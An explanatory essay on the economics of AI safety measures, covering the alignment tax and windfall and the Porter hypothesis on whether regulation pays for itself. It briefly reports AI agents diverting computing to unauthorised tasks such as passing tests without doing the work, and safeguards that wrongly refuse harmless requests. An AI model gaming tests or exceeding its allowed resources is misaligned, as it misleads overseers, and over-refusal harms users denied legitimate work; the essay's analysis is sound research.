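# When cost savings and AI safety point the same way, and when they do not

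## What does it mean for a safety measure to pay for itself?

A safety measure is anything a company does to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A company might test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, run a second model that screens what users type, or have an employee approve large refunds before a chatbot issues them. Each of these costs something, but some also save or earn money, for example by reducing wasted computing time or persuading a cautious customer to sign a contract. People who say a measure "pays for itself" may mean that it lowers this month's bills, that it could avert a lawsuit some day, or that its benefits exceed its costs once benefits to people outside the company are counted. A company will act on some of these claims far more readily than on others.

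### Private and social return

The private return on a measure is what the company that pays for it gains, minus what it costs that company:

private return = operating costs saved + own losses avoided + extra revenue − cost of the measure

The social return starts from the private return and adds the gains and losses of everyone else.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $10,000 a month. Each month it saves $4,000 in operating costs, avoids $3,000 of the company's own losses and brings in $2,000 of extra revenue. The company gets back $9,000, so its private return is −$1,000. The measure also spares other people $20,000 of harm. Society as a whole gains $19,000, but a company that looks only at its own accounts will turn the measure down.

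Economists call the 20 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so never enters the company's accounts. The closest precedent is in cybersecurity. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) counts the work of finding and fixing a breach, the loss of customers and any legal liability as private costs. If the same breach passes malware to a supplier, the supplier's lost sales are an externality. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, gives the example of a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent. The victim bears a cost that the product's price does not include. According to the same survey, the incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when the harm is diffuse,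 delayed or hard to trace.

Externalities can also be benefits. When a company finds a new way to make models safer, its rivals can often copy the result without paying for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with the large upfront cost of exploratory work, probably result in too little safety research.

Some of the "others" in the sum are business partners. Many AI products involve both a provider, which supplies the model, and a deployer, which builds it into a product or service. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies that run customer chatbots on one provider's model. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's equations, the deployer's profit is its sales revenue minus production costs,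 the cost of safety accidents, the access fee it pays for the model, and its own safety spending. The provider's profit is the access fees minus the cost of running the model and its own safety spending. The basic version of the provider's equation doesn't include accidents, so a safer model benefits the provider only to the extent that deployers will pay more for it.

A safety measure can raise the combined profit of a provider and its deployers while lowering the provider's own, even before counting effects on anyone outside the industry. Suppose a provider spends 10 on a measure worth 14 to its deployers but can raise its fees by only 8. Together they gain 4, but the provider loses 2. Whether a measure pays for itself therefore depends on whether we count only the provider's profit or the deployers' as well.

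The social return can be lower than the private one, so more safety spending is not guaranteed to help. The economist Gabor Pinter gives an example in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work that the test was meant to check. The more the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every firm. Each owner allows for its own exposure to that loss but treats its probability as fixed, because one firm alone barely changes it. In Pinter's numerical example, owners keep installing AI capacity until another unit costs them 0.200 and returns 0.200, at which point the return to society is about 0.141.

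So far this is the familiar case of a company ignoring a risk it helps create. Pinter then lets owners buy verification, such as hidden tests that stop an agent from getting credit for code that does not do what the firm needs. A firm that verifies more expects to profit, at the current wage, because its agent does more useful work. But when all firms verify more, production expands, they bid up wages, and each earns less from the extra work than it expected. Firms in the model would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk. With common risk, the benefit to other firms may or may not outweigh the wage effect, though a small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare in the model. The model's economy is stylised, with a fixed supply of labour, so it can't be used to estimate real magnitudes, but it is a reason to work out the gain to others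 case by case instead of assuming it is positive.

### Four groups of measures

We can sort most measures by whether the company gains overall and whether society does. When the company gains, the source of the money also matters. The table applies the calculation to four hypothetical measures, each costing 10.

| Group | Operating costs saved | Own losses avoided | Extra revenue | Private return | Gain to others | Social return |
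|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts running costs | 12 | 1 | 0 | +3 | 5 | +8 |
| Pays only through avoided losses or extra sales | 4 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 20 | +22 |
| Worth taking for society, not for the company | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 20 | +19 |
| Not worth taking | 1 | 1 | 0 | −8 | 2 | −6 |

A company might cut its running costs by removing tools that an AI agent never needs. The agent can then do less damage, and the company's next invoice is lower because it no longer pays for the model to read descriptions of those tools with every request.

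Gordon and colleagues point out that when a security investment works, the breach it prevented is by definition never observed. To show a saving, a manager has to compare the breaches that happened with a forecast of those that would have happened without the investment. Gordon and colleagues consider this much harder to sell to senior management than an ordinary cost saving, let alone a project that brings in revenue, and they see a strong tendency to underinvest until a major breach occurs. They were writing about computer security in 2015, but the difficulty looks at least as great for AI, where companies have a shorter record of accidents from which to forecast. Managers can therefore fund a measure that cuts ordinary costs and reject one that avoids losses, even when both have the same estimated private return, so the two belong in separate groups.

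A measure can move from one group to another without any change in the technology. The earlier example, which loses the company 1 and spares others 20, would move if courts made the company compensate victims for 2 of that 20. The company's own avoided losses would rise from 3 to 5, the gain to others would fall from 20 to 18, and the private return would become +1. The social return would still be 19, ignoring legal costs, but the company would now have a reason to adopt the measure.

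A fall in price can have the same effect, but people often give it too much credit. A measure that brought no savings, avoided losses or extra sales would lose money at any price above zero. If the measure's cost drops from 10 to 6, the company comes out 3 ahead, but it still spends 6 to save 4 in running costs. The profit depends entirely on the 5 it expects from avoided losses and extra sales.

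*can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an example of the distinction. In it, a check makes an AI system's action 100 times as expensive. If the company applies the check to every action, its computing bill rises by 9,900%. If it checks only the one action in a thousand that could do catastrophic damage, the bill rises by about 10%. Many companies could accept a 10% increase, and a regulator could require it with much less resistance. But the check still raises the bill, so a company that cares only about cost will leave it out.

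### The alignment tax

AI researchers usually use the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance given up to make an AI system safe rather than merely useful. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe eliminates all of its performance.

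Most real cases lie in between, and the tax takes several forms. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022): lost performance, the expense of development, and delay. The first two can both involve computing costs. Some of these are direct, since content filters need their own computing power to check a model's inputs and outputs. Extra computing can also measure lost performance. Leike proposes asking how much more computing a safer model needs to match the quality of the less safe one. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. Leike adds that writing four answers on a tenth of all tasks would be a 40% tax, but by the same counting it should be 30%, since only three of the four answers are extra.

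Percentages like these are only informative if we know what they are percentages of. Leike considers a case in which alignment work would make up 1% of a new system's development cost. A 1,000% tax on that work would bring it to 11%, a much smaller burden than the tax rate suggests.

When a safeguard wrongly refuses harmless requests, the model loses performance in a way that standard tests of ability can miss. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious safeguards at launch made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Safeguards can also make answers worse without blocking requests, so a company that counts only refusals will underestimate the loss. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests, many of which only look dangerous. On the hardest set of requests, the loss in answer quality closely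 tracked the rise in refusals. On two other sets, answers got worse even though refusals barely rose in most settings.

Delay costs money because customers who would have bought the less safe system have to wait, and may go to a competitor. The delay can shrink with practice. Leike recalled that turning a raw model into a usable, aligned one took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, an early large language model, and about three by 2022, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike also warned against assuming the trend would continue, because more capable models would at some point need new techniques.

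The term "alignment tax" was in use long before it had an exact definition. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines it for lost performance only. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and that abilities such as arithmetic or translation correspond to others. The tax rate, τ, is the square of the share of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the ability directions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, training can push the model towards safety without affecting any ability. Training can move a model only a limited distance, and within that limit it can achieve a fraction √(1 − τ) of the greatest possible safety gain without changing any ability. When τ is 0.36, that fraction is 80%.

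The rate measures how entangled safety and an ability are, but because it is a square, it drops the sign and doesn't show whether improving one helps or harms the other. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of ability, but the rate is also 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction, and then a gain in one is a gain in the other. Young's formulas allow for this in a separate result, called a "negative tax", in which improving an ability also improves safety.

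### The alignment windfall

A safety measure with a negative alignment tax makes the system safer and leaves the company better off after counting every cost and benefit. James Brady, head of engineering at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, called this an alignment windfall in a February 2024 post on the company's blog. Brady defines alignment taxes and windfalls by their expected effect on a company's bottom line over the next three to twelve months. This horizon is so short that a measure that costs 10 now and returns 8 in each of the following two years counts as a tax, even though the company profits from it over its life.

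Brady's main example is Elicit itself, whose software breaks a research question into small steps that a person can check, instead of asking one large model for an answer. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so they pay for accuracy, and Brady holds that making the product valuable and making it trustworthy are the same job. Brady also says that training a model on human ratings of its answers easily repays its cost, though Young cites studies in which such training lowered scores on reasoning tests.

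Brady's more general argument is that companies look hard for profit among the taxes and windfalls they know about, but they know only some of those that exist. Start-ups work in short cycles and mostly improve what they already have. A company that does find a windfall has a strong incentive to keep it secret from competitors. So there are two ways to get more safety out of profit-seeking companies. Governments and the public can change which measures are profitable, through regulation or through customers who care about safety. Researchers can also find and publicise measures that are already profitable, which companies will then adopt out of self-interest.

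Brady has a commercial interest in the example and bases the account of start-ups mainly on experience. The post also doesn't fully connect a product's accuracy today to the long-run safety of much more powerful systems, which its definition of a windfall is meant to capture. Still, the claim about knowledge does not depend on Elicit. If companies overlook profitable safety measures, telling them costs little and may be enough. The obvious objection is that companies which search for profit as hard as Brady describes should not overlook much of it. Economists were arguing over that objection long before AI, in the dispute over the Porter hypothesis, which holds that strict, well-designed regulation can trigger innovation that offsets some or all of its cost.

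## If a safety measure saves money, why would a company need to be told?

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, began the dispute in 1991 with a short essay in *Scientific American* arguing that strict pollution rules often make companies more competitive. Economists had generally assumed that such rules lower profits by diverting money and staff from production. Porter and van der Linde made the case at length in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995).

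Porter and van der Linde see pollution as a sign of waste. A factory has already paid for the chemicals that leave through its chimney or drain, and it pays again to store, handle and dispose of the waste. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater, the company redesigned the process that produced the wastewater. It then needed less caustic soda and could reuse part of the waste as a raw material. The redesign cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year. Porter and van der Linde call such gains innovation offsets.

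Some innovations, such as a better way of treating toxic waste, only lower the cost of obeying a rule. Porter and van der Linde base their claim on innovations that also improve the product or the way a company makes it, because those can return more than the rule costs. In AI, a cheaper misuse classifier (a second model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content) only lowers the cost of catching misuse, whereas removing an agent's unneeded tools also makes the product cheaper to run.

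The comparison with waste fits only some AI harms. An answer that helps a paying customer plan a fraud takes no more computing than a harmless one, and the provider collects the same fee. Porter and van der Linde noted a similar exception in nitrogen oxides, pollutants that often form when fuel burns efficiently, and called it an anomaly. Misuse is too large a part of AI risk to dismiss as an anomaly.

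Porter and van der Linde argue that companies can miss ways to save money because managers have incomplete information, limited attention, and interests that can differ from the company's. Economists like to say that nobody finds $10 bills on the ground because someone would already have picked them up, but this assumes companies know all their options. A good rule can point managers to likely waste or make them measure it. One American law, for example, required more than 20,000 plants to report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals. A rule can also assure companies that a clean investment will keep its value, put pressure on complacent managers, and stop a competitor from gaining an advantage by not investing when others do.

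Porter and van der Linde also admit that innovation can't always cover the whole cost of a rule, especially in the early years. They still want the rule in those cases, for the sake of the environment. They think rules should be strict but should leave the choice of method to industry. A company can meet a lax rule by attaching a filter to the end of a pipe, while a strict one may force it to redesign the process, and the savings come from the redesign.

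Some direct evidence of overlooked savings comes from Green Lights, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Companies that joined promised to examine their electricity use and received advice in return. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years. These companies may have had more to gain than others, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of how common such savings are. But it does suggest that advice and some prodding can be enough to get companies to act on them.

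### Three versions of the claim

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) separates three claims that people often confuse. The weak version is that well-designed regulation spurs innovation, which may or may not be good for the company. Few economists object to this, and John Hicks proposed a related idea in 1932. The narrow version is that flexible rules give companies more reason to innovate than rules that prescribe a method. The strong version is that the innovation often more than repays the cost of the rule. Both sides accept that this sometimes happens, and they mostly disagree about how often.

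Suppose a law requires AI providers to screen requests for help with biological weapons. Engineers respond by developing a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, which screens requests at a hundredth of the previous cost. That would support the weak version. If engineers developed the probe only where the law let providers choose the screening method, it would support the narrow version too. The strong version would also require the provider to be more profitable than if the law had never passed, which a lower screening cost alone can't achieve.

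### The case against free savings

The best-known reply, *Tightening Environmental Standards* (Palmer, Oates and Portney, 1995), appeared in the same journal issue. It argues that full offsets are special cases and that a rule's environmental benefits have to justify its cost. Its theoretical argument is that a rule takes options away from a company and adds none. If the cleaner process were more profitable, a company that seeks profit would already be using it, so the rule lowers profit or at best leaves it unchanged.

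This argument assumes that companies know what is profitable. If they don't, critics ask why a regulator would know better. *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, from Resources for the Future, the research organisation where Palmer and Portney worked, argues that if a company lacks the information to identify a good investment, a government agency probably has even less. A large, complicated company might hide waste from investors who could otherwise buy it and run it better, but it would hide that waste from officials too.

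Missing a saving may not be a mistake, because searching costs money. Suppose it costs 10 to investigate a possible change, and one investigation in twenty finds a saving worth 100. The expected gain is only 5, so a sensible company doesn't look. If a rule makes twenty companies look, they spend 200 in total and gain 100. The one that finds the saving can truthfully report that the rule made it 90 richer, and anyone collecting success stories will find that company first. Resources for the Future therefore wants failures counted along with successes. Richard Morgenstern, an economist who contributed to The Environmental Forum's *The Porter Hypothesis* (1999), compares selective case studies to looking only at the winners of a race.

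According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, a summary of the exchange, the critics cited official data that put American spending on pollution control at $102 billion in 1992 and the offsets at less than $2 billion. Officials at Dow and three other companies that Porter and van der Linde had held up as examples told the critics that environmental protection was a significant net cost overall.

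Porter and van der Linde have reasonable answers to such figures. They point out that the price of a filter is easy to record but the savings from a redesign are not, and they blame badly designed rules for stifling innovation. These answers explain why the data might understate offsets, but they don't establish that offsets usually exceed costs. Porter and van der Linde concede that a list of cases can't replace careful testing across many industries.

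Bernard Sinclair-Desgagné, another contributor to the 1999 forum, notes that innovation takes managers' time, and that a fair account would value that time at what it could have earned elsewhere. This seems especially important for AI companies, where the engineer who builds a safeguard could often have been improving the product. Porter and van der Linde reply that companies have given so little attention to environmental innovation that the returns should still be high. The same could be true of AI safety, which is a young field, but someone would have to show it for each measure.

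### How a profitable measure can go unused

Later economists tried to state exactly when Porter could be right. *Can Environmental Regulations be Good for Business?* (Ambec and Barla, 2006) concludes from this work that either managers must not be maximising profit, or there must be a second failure besides the pollution that the rule happens to reduce. An AI company could meet these conditions in several ways.

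**Managers procrastinate.** In the simplest case, a safety measure costs *c* one year and brings a benefit *V* the next. Managers ordinarily discount money a year away by a factor δ, slightly below 1. A manager who procrastinates also multiplies everything in the future by a factor β, also below 1. While the cost and benefit are both in the future, β applies to both and cancels out, so the manager plans to invest if *c* < δ*V*. Once the cost is immediate, β reduces only the benefit, so the manager invests only if *c* < βδ*V*. The manager therefore keeps postponing any measure whose cost falls between βδ*V* and δ*V*.

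In the earlier example, a measure costs 10 now and returns 8 in each of the following two years. With δ at 0.9, the returns are worth about 13.7, so the manager schedules the work for next year. But when next year arrives, with β at 0.7, the returns feel worth only about 9.6, and the manager puts the work off again. A rule with a deadline would make the company money by preventing this delay.

Procrastination can explain the delay only if the manager doesn't foresee it and the owners let it continue. Ambec and Barla point out that a manager who did foresee it could commit the company in advance, for example by seeking an environmental certificate that requires continuous improvement. In an AI company, the measures most likely to be put off this way are those that take weeks of engineering now and save a little on every request afterwards. A company could test this explanation against its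 old project plans. Procrastination is plausible if a measure with a good expected return was repeatedly postponed for work that returned less. If that work returned more, the manager was right to wait.

When the problem is procrastination, a fixed deadline may help more than freedom to choose a method. Ambec and Barla doubt that flexible rules are always the best way to overcome inertia, so the narrow version may not hold for every kind of failure.

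A manager who dislikes a loss more than they like an equal gain will also spend too little on research that would be profitable on average. A rule corrects this only if it raises the reward for successful research by more than it raises the reward for unsuccessful research, and it is hard to know in advance whether a given AI rule would do that.

**Managers exaggerate the cost.** Here the manager knows about the saving and hides it. *A theoretical foundation of the Porter hypothesis* (Ambec and Barla, 2001) shows how a rule could then raise profit. In its model, only the manager knows whether a research project has produced a cleaner and more productive technology. The owners have to pay a bonus for a report of success, because the manager could otherwise claim that costs are still high and benefit from the difference. The manager's pay rises with output, so the owners would like to discourage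 this lie by cutting production whenever the manager reports failure. But the cut would hurt the owners too, and the manager expects them to back down.

A pollution tax or a limit on production makes the threat believable. The owners can then pay a smaller bonus, and research becomes a better investment for them. They gain overall if they save more on the bonus than they spend obeying the rule.

For this to apply to an AI company, the staff who build or run its models would have to know the true cost of a safeguard, gain by overstating it, and report to executives who can't check. The rule would also have to burden models without the safeguard more than models with it. Staff would find it hard to exaggerate computing costs, which a company can meter, but could more easily exaggerate the damage to a model's quality or the months of work involved.

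Executives could ask a second team for an independent estimate of the measure's cost and later compare both estimates with the actual cost. Mostly overestimates would suggest self-interest, since honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions. Executives would need to use internal estimates, because companies that oppose a rule also have reason to inflate their public ones. If a second estimate is enough to expose the problem, the company can solve it without a regulator.

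**Rivals would get much of the benefit.** Managers may know that a safeguard would save money and still be right not to invest in it. Suppose research on a safeguard costs a company 10 and saves it 7, and its only rival can copy the result and save 7 as well. If only one company does the research, it loses 3. If both do such research and copy from each other, each spends 10, saves 14 and gains 4. But each would gain 7 by copying the other's research and doing none of its own, so neither starts. A rule that makes both invest leaves both better off.

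Ambec and Barla describe a model by the economist Robert Mohr in which companies similarly benefit from each other's experience. A new technology becomes more productive as the whole industry learns to use it, so each company waits for another to go through the expensive early stage.

The companies in these examples already know about the profitable safety measures, so Brady's remedy of finding and publicising them would achieve nothing. The argument also depends on what rivals gain by copying a safeguard. If they save money, it supports the strong version. If their systems become safer at a net cost to them, it is a good argument for public research funding but not for a profitable rule. One could check by finding competitors that adopted a published safety technique and measuring how their running costs changed. One could also check how long companies manage to keep such techniques to themselves.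 Brady expects them to guard a profitable discovery closely, and the better they succeed, the less this explanation applies.

Even where the benefits do spill over to others, regulation is an imperfect remedy. Resources for the Future considers a research subsidy more direct, and doubts that either policy would favour domestic companies much because knowledge crosses borders so easily. Ambec and colleagues cite a model in which a tighter cap on emissions cuts the use of fossil fuels, which reduces the reward for burning them efficiently. A rule that sharply restricted AI agents could likewise reduce the reward for making them safer.

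**Buyers would pay more if every company improved.** Ambec and colleagues also describe a model in which a few companies sell differentiated products and a minimum standard of environmental quality raises all their profits. Each would gain if they all improved, but none can make that happen alone. AI suppliers could face a similar problem. Hospitals, for example, might pay more for AI tools if they trusted the whole category, but have no way to verify one supplier's claim to be safer. The first supplier to improve would then bear the cost and get little of the extra revenue.

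Buyers would have to value safety enough to cover its cost, and they would have to keep paying extra once every product meets the standard. Ambec and Barla review studies in which products with environmental labels had higher prices or larger market shares, but they caution that these studies don't show whether people would pay more after a rule had made the products cleaner. A label may be valuable mainly because most competitors lack it. To test this for AI, a researcher could offer professional buyers a choice of tools, first with one supplier certified and then with all of them certified, and see whether the total they are willing to spend goes up. If buyers already pay a single certified supplier enough extra to cover the cost of safety, no rule is needed.

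Rules can also raise some companies' profits by hurting their competitors, even if the rules save no money. In one model that Ambec and Barla discuss, a strict rule commits a country's companies to heavy spending on cost-cutting research, which gives them an advantage over foreign competitors. The result depends on very specific conditions. Shaw and Stroup, in *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?*, give a simpler example. Restrictions on logging in public forests raised the price of timber, which helped companies such as Weyerhaeuser that mostly cut trees on their own land. A large AI company's support for a safety rule is therefore not enough to show that the rule saves money, because the company may instead expect smaller rivals to struggle with the paperwork.

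### Carrying the hypothesis over to AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) draws on Porter's work to propose a market in permits for AI computation. In many existing permit markets, a regulator sets an acceptable amount of pollution per unit of output and gives each company allowances to match. Companies that need fewer can sell the rest to companies that need more. Bornstein and Bedi want to reward efficient computing in a similar way, to cut emissions and help universities and smaller companies compete. They focus on efficiency and treat safety as a secondary concern.

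Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. American export rules restricted China's access to advanced chips, and DeepSeek developed techniques that let it match leading models at a fraction of the computing cost. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the restrictions encouraged this. If they did, the case supports the weak version but not the strong one, because DeepSeek could have used the same techniques with unlimited chips. To show that the rules left DeepSeek better off, one would have to argue that it would never have looked for those techniques without them. The United States also designed the rules to slow Chinese AI down, which makes them very different from the carefully crafted regulation Porter had in mind.

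Bornstein and Bedi's other example fits the critics' view better. Google cut its emissions per AI prompt more than thirtyfold. Even without a permit scheme, it had a reason to do so, because its electricity and water bills would fall, though Bornstein and Bedi allow that its own climate pledge may have contributed. They consider such incentives too weak, because total emissions from AI kept rising as people used it more. The same could happen with safety measures that save money. If a company halves the harm per conversation but the number of conversations triples, total harm rises by half.

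Their idea that comes closest to safety is a deposit, which a developer would pay in advance and get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, as the narrow version recommends, and would not depend on finding savings that the developer had overlooked. It would give the developer a new reason to prevent harm, but only harm that a regulator could detect and trace to the model before the deposit was due back.

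## Has regulation paid for itself in other industries?

Economists have tested the Porter hypothesis for about thirty years, mostly on pollution rules. They often find that regulation leads to innovation, but much less often that the innovation repays the cost of the rule. They have studied safety rules less. But workplace injuries and nuclear shutdowns are in one way a better guide to AI accidents than pollution is, because they can cost a company a lot of money even without a fine.

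### Do strict rules lead to innovation?

In an early test, published in 1997 and described by Ambec and colleagues, Jaffe and Palmer used spending on pollution control to measure how strict the rules were. When that spending was 1% higher, total research spending was 0.15% higher, but the number of successful patent applications did not change significantly. For an industry that spends $100 million a year on research, the estimate implies only $1.5 million of extra research if pollution-control costs rise by 10%. Spending is also a poor measure of strictness, since an old factory may spend more than a new one to obey the same rule.

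Later studies that counted only environmental patents did find more of them where regulation was stricter. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that regulation generally increased green innovation. This is good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, but none of these results shows that companies gained more than they spent on complying.

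A 2010 study by Paul Lanoie, who also co-wrote Ambec's review, and other economists examined how regulation affected innovation and, in turn, business performance. It used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies that saw their regulation as stricter innovated more, and this innovation improved their performance. But the rules also hurt performance directly, so on average innovation made up for only part of the loss.

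The answer may depend on how long after a rule change researchers measure its effects. Another study by Lanoie and others, of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, had a slightly positive effect in the second, and led to gains in the third and fourth that more than made up for the initial loss. Most earlier studies had compared rules and productivity in the same year, which gives firms no time to redesign their processes.

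### The effect on productivity

Most researchers test whether a rule repaid its cost by looking at productivity, the output a company gets from its workers, equipment and materials. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, a review of this research, explains that pollution control lowers productivity almost by definition, because equipment such as a filter counts as an input but cleaner air isn't counted as output. A company that devotes 2% of its costs to pollution control should therefore look about 2% less productive. If its productivity falls by less, some of the spending has probably paid for itself. If it falls by more, the rule has costs beyond the company's pollution-control budget.

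The largest American study is evidence against Porter's hypothesis. Under US clean-air law, regulators decide each year whether a county meets national standards for several pollutants. If a county fails on one of them, factories there that emit a lot of it face much stricter rules. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records from 1972 to 1993. It compared the same factories in years with and without the stricter rules, and used low-emitting factories to account for other changes in the local economy. The stricter rules were associated with a 2.6% fall in productivity.

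Greenstone and colleagues think the true loss was larger, because factories can raise their prices and most records include revenue but not physical output. A factory that makes less and charges more can therefore look as productive as before. The records for ready-mixed concrete include both. Strict rules reduced the revenue that concrete plants earned from a given set of inputs by only 0.6%, but prices rose by 2.7%. Physical output from the same inputs therefore fell by about 3.3%, although that last estimate is not statistically significant.

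The records also leave out factories that closed, which were probably the ones the rules hurt most. Strict rules raised the yearly closure rate by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.7%. After correcting for prices and closures, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that productivity fell by 4.8%, a loss of about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits at the time. Companies passed some of that loss on to their customers through higher prices.

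Unlike the factories in Quebec, these factories did not do better as time passed. Greenstone and colleagues repeated the analysis for factories with at least three years of records. The loss was 1.7% when they counted only the current year's rules and 3.1% when they added the effects of the previous two years' rules.

This may not be a fair test of Porter's argument, because he wanted rules that let companies choose their own methods, and the American rules of this period mostly required factories to install specific equipment. The study is strong evidence about the cost of such equipment rules, but weaker evidence about the cost of flexible ones.

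Under these rules, organic chemical plants lost about 17% of their productivity, but pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%. Rules on carbon monoxide also seemed to raise productivity at oil refineries, where other economists had already found the best-known American example supporting Porter.

In *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (1998), Berman and Bui studied refineries around Los Angeles, which had some of the worst air and strictest rules in the country. They identified 11 local regulations that affected refineries between 1979 and 1992. An average refinery invested about $3 million to comply with a new regulation and about $5 million when an existing one became stricter. Yet from 1987 to 1992, when many of these rules took effect, productivity rose at the Los Angeles refineries and fell at refineries elsewhere, a difference of 5 percentage points. Pollution control cost the Los Angeles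 refineries about 2% of their output, so if it had contributed nothing to production, we would have expected a loss of 2 points.

The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 7 to 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 20. The 1987 figures also lack about 40% of refinery inputs. Berman and Bui reply that the records for 1982 and 1992 cover practically every refinery and show the same 5-point difference. Those records establish that productivity rose faster in Los Angeles, but with so few refineries there, something other than the rules could have caused the difference.

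Berman and Bui's interviews make the rules a more plausible cause. Plant managers and engineers told them that having to comply had made refineries redesign their processes carefully. Some, for example, began generating electricity from waste gases, which cut pollution and saved energy.

Other evidence on refineries is less favourable. Greenstone and colleagues found that, across all the rules together, the gain from carbon monoxide rules and the loss from sulphur dioxide rules roughly cancelled out. *Environmental Regulation, Abatement, and Productivity*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that pollution control lowered productivity at refineries and paper mills between 1974 and 2000. Refineries may have recovered most of what they spent, and some may have recovered all of it, but there is little evidence that they made a profit.

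If the new processes were profitable, refineries in Texas should have copied them. Berman and Bui offer two reasons why they might not have. First, the equipment was expensive. A refinery in Los Angeles could buy it knowing that its local competitors had to meet the same rules, but a refinery in Texas would have taken on an expense its competitors could avoid. Second, refineries elsewhere didn't know how well the equipment would work or whether their own regulators would soon require something similar, so it made sense to let refineries in Los Angeles pay to try it first. On this second account, the Texan managers hadn't overlooked a saving, because they didn't yet know whether there was one.

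### How an industry can gain when its companies lose

In 1998 China introduced stricter rules on sulphur dioxide in about half of its prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. *Greening to grow* (Lu and Pless, 2026) compares companies in these prefectures with companies elsewhere. Relative to unregulated companies, productivity rose by about 5% in less polluting industries and stayed about the same in the most polluting ones.

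Some of this gain came from companies that bought newer machinery or used their materials more efficiently, and some came from weaker companies closing and from workers, capital and sales moving to stronger ones. Closures can raise an industry's productivity even if the rule makes every company in it worse off. Suppose three factories of equal size produce 70, 100 and 130 units per worker, an average of 100. A rule reduces each factory's output by 5 units per worker, and the weakest, now at 65, closes. The other two produce 95 and 125, an average of 110, so the industry's productivity has risen by 10% even though each factory's has fallen.

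The surviving factories may still earn more than before if they win the closed factory's customers. But that profit depends on a competitor closing, which a manager deciding whether to adopt the cleaner process voluntarily could not count on. An AI rule that drove the most careless suppliers out of business could likewise raise the industry's average performance without saving any supplier money.

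Economists disagree about what happened to the Chinese companies that survived. *The geography of pollution regulation and productivity* (Chen, Wu and Yun, 2025) studied the same policy and also found that it drove out the least productive companies. The survivors innovated more, burned less coal and changed what they made, but their productivity grew more slowly over ten years. Companies that had been highly productive at the start lost the most, because they did more to cut pollution. These findings fit the weak version of the hypothesis and contradict the strong one.

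Lu and Pless's estimates have also changed. An earlier version of their study, *Induced Innovation from Environmental Regulation*, put the gains at 8.6% for cleaner companies and 1.7% for dirtier ones. In that version, dirty companies looked 6.8% less productive when compared with clean companies in the same regulated places, but slightly more productive when compared with companies in unregulated places. The clean companies were a poor comparison group because they had also gained from the policy.

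This matters for the American results because Greenstone and colleagues also used cleaner factories in the same counties in their comparison. If those factories gained from the rules, the estimated loss is too large. But Greenstone and colleagues suspect that the rules burdened some of the factories they had classed as clean, which would make the estimated loss too small.

China's water rules seem to have been far more expensive. A monitoring station measures the pollution that flows down to it, so officials have reason to be stricter with factories just upstream than with those just downstream. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018) compares the two groups. In polluting industries, upstream companies emitted 48% less but were 27% less productive. Other industries had no such gap, which suggests that regulation was the cause.

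Results vary too much for any single study to settle the question. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, collected more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. The typical rule may still have had a cost, because an estimate as imprecise as the one for Los Angeles refineries would be insignificant whether the true effect was a large gain or a moderate loss.

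Positive effects were more likely in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of factories, companies or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, since Porter was interested in the competitiveness of nations. But a country can gain when workers and money move from weak companies to better ones, possibly in other industries, without the weak companies sharing in that gain. The studies of companies, where positive effects were rarer, are therefore better evidence of whether companies will adopt a measure voluntarily.

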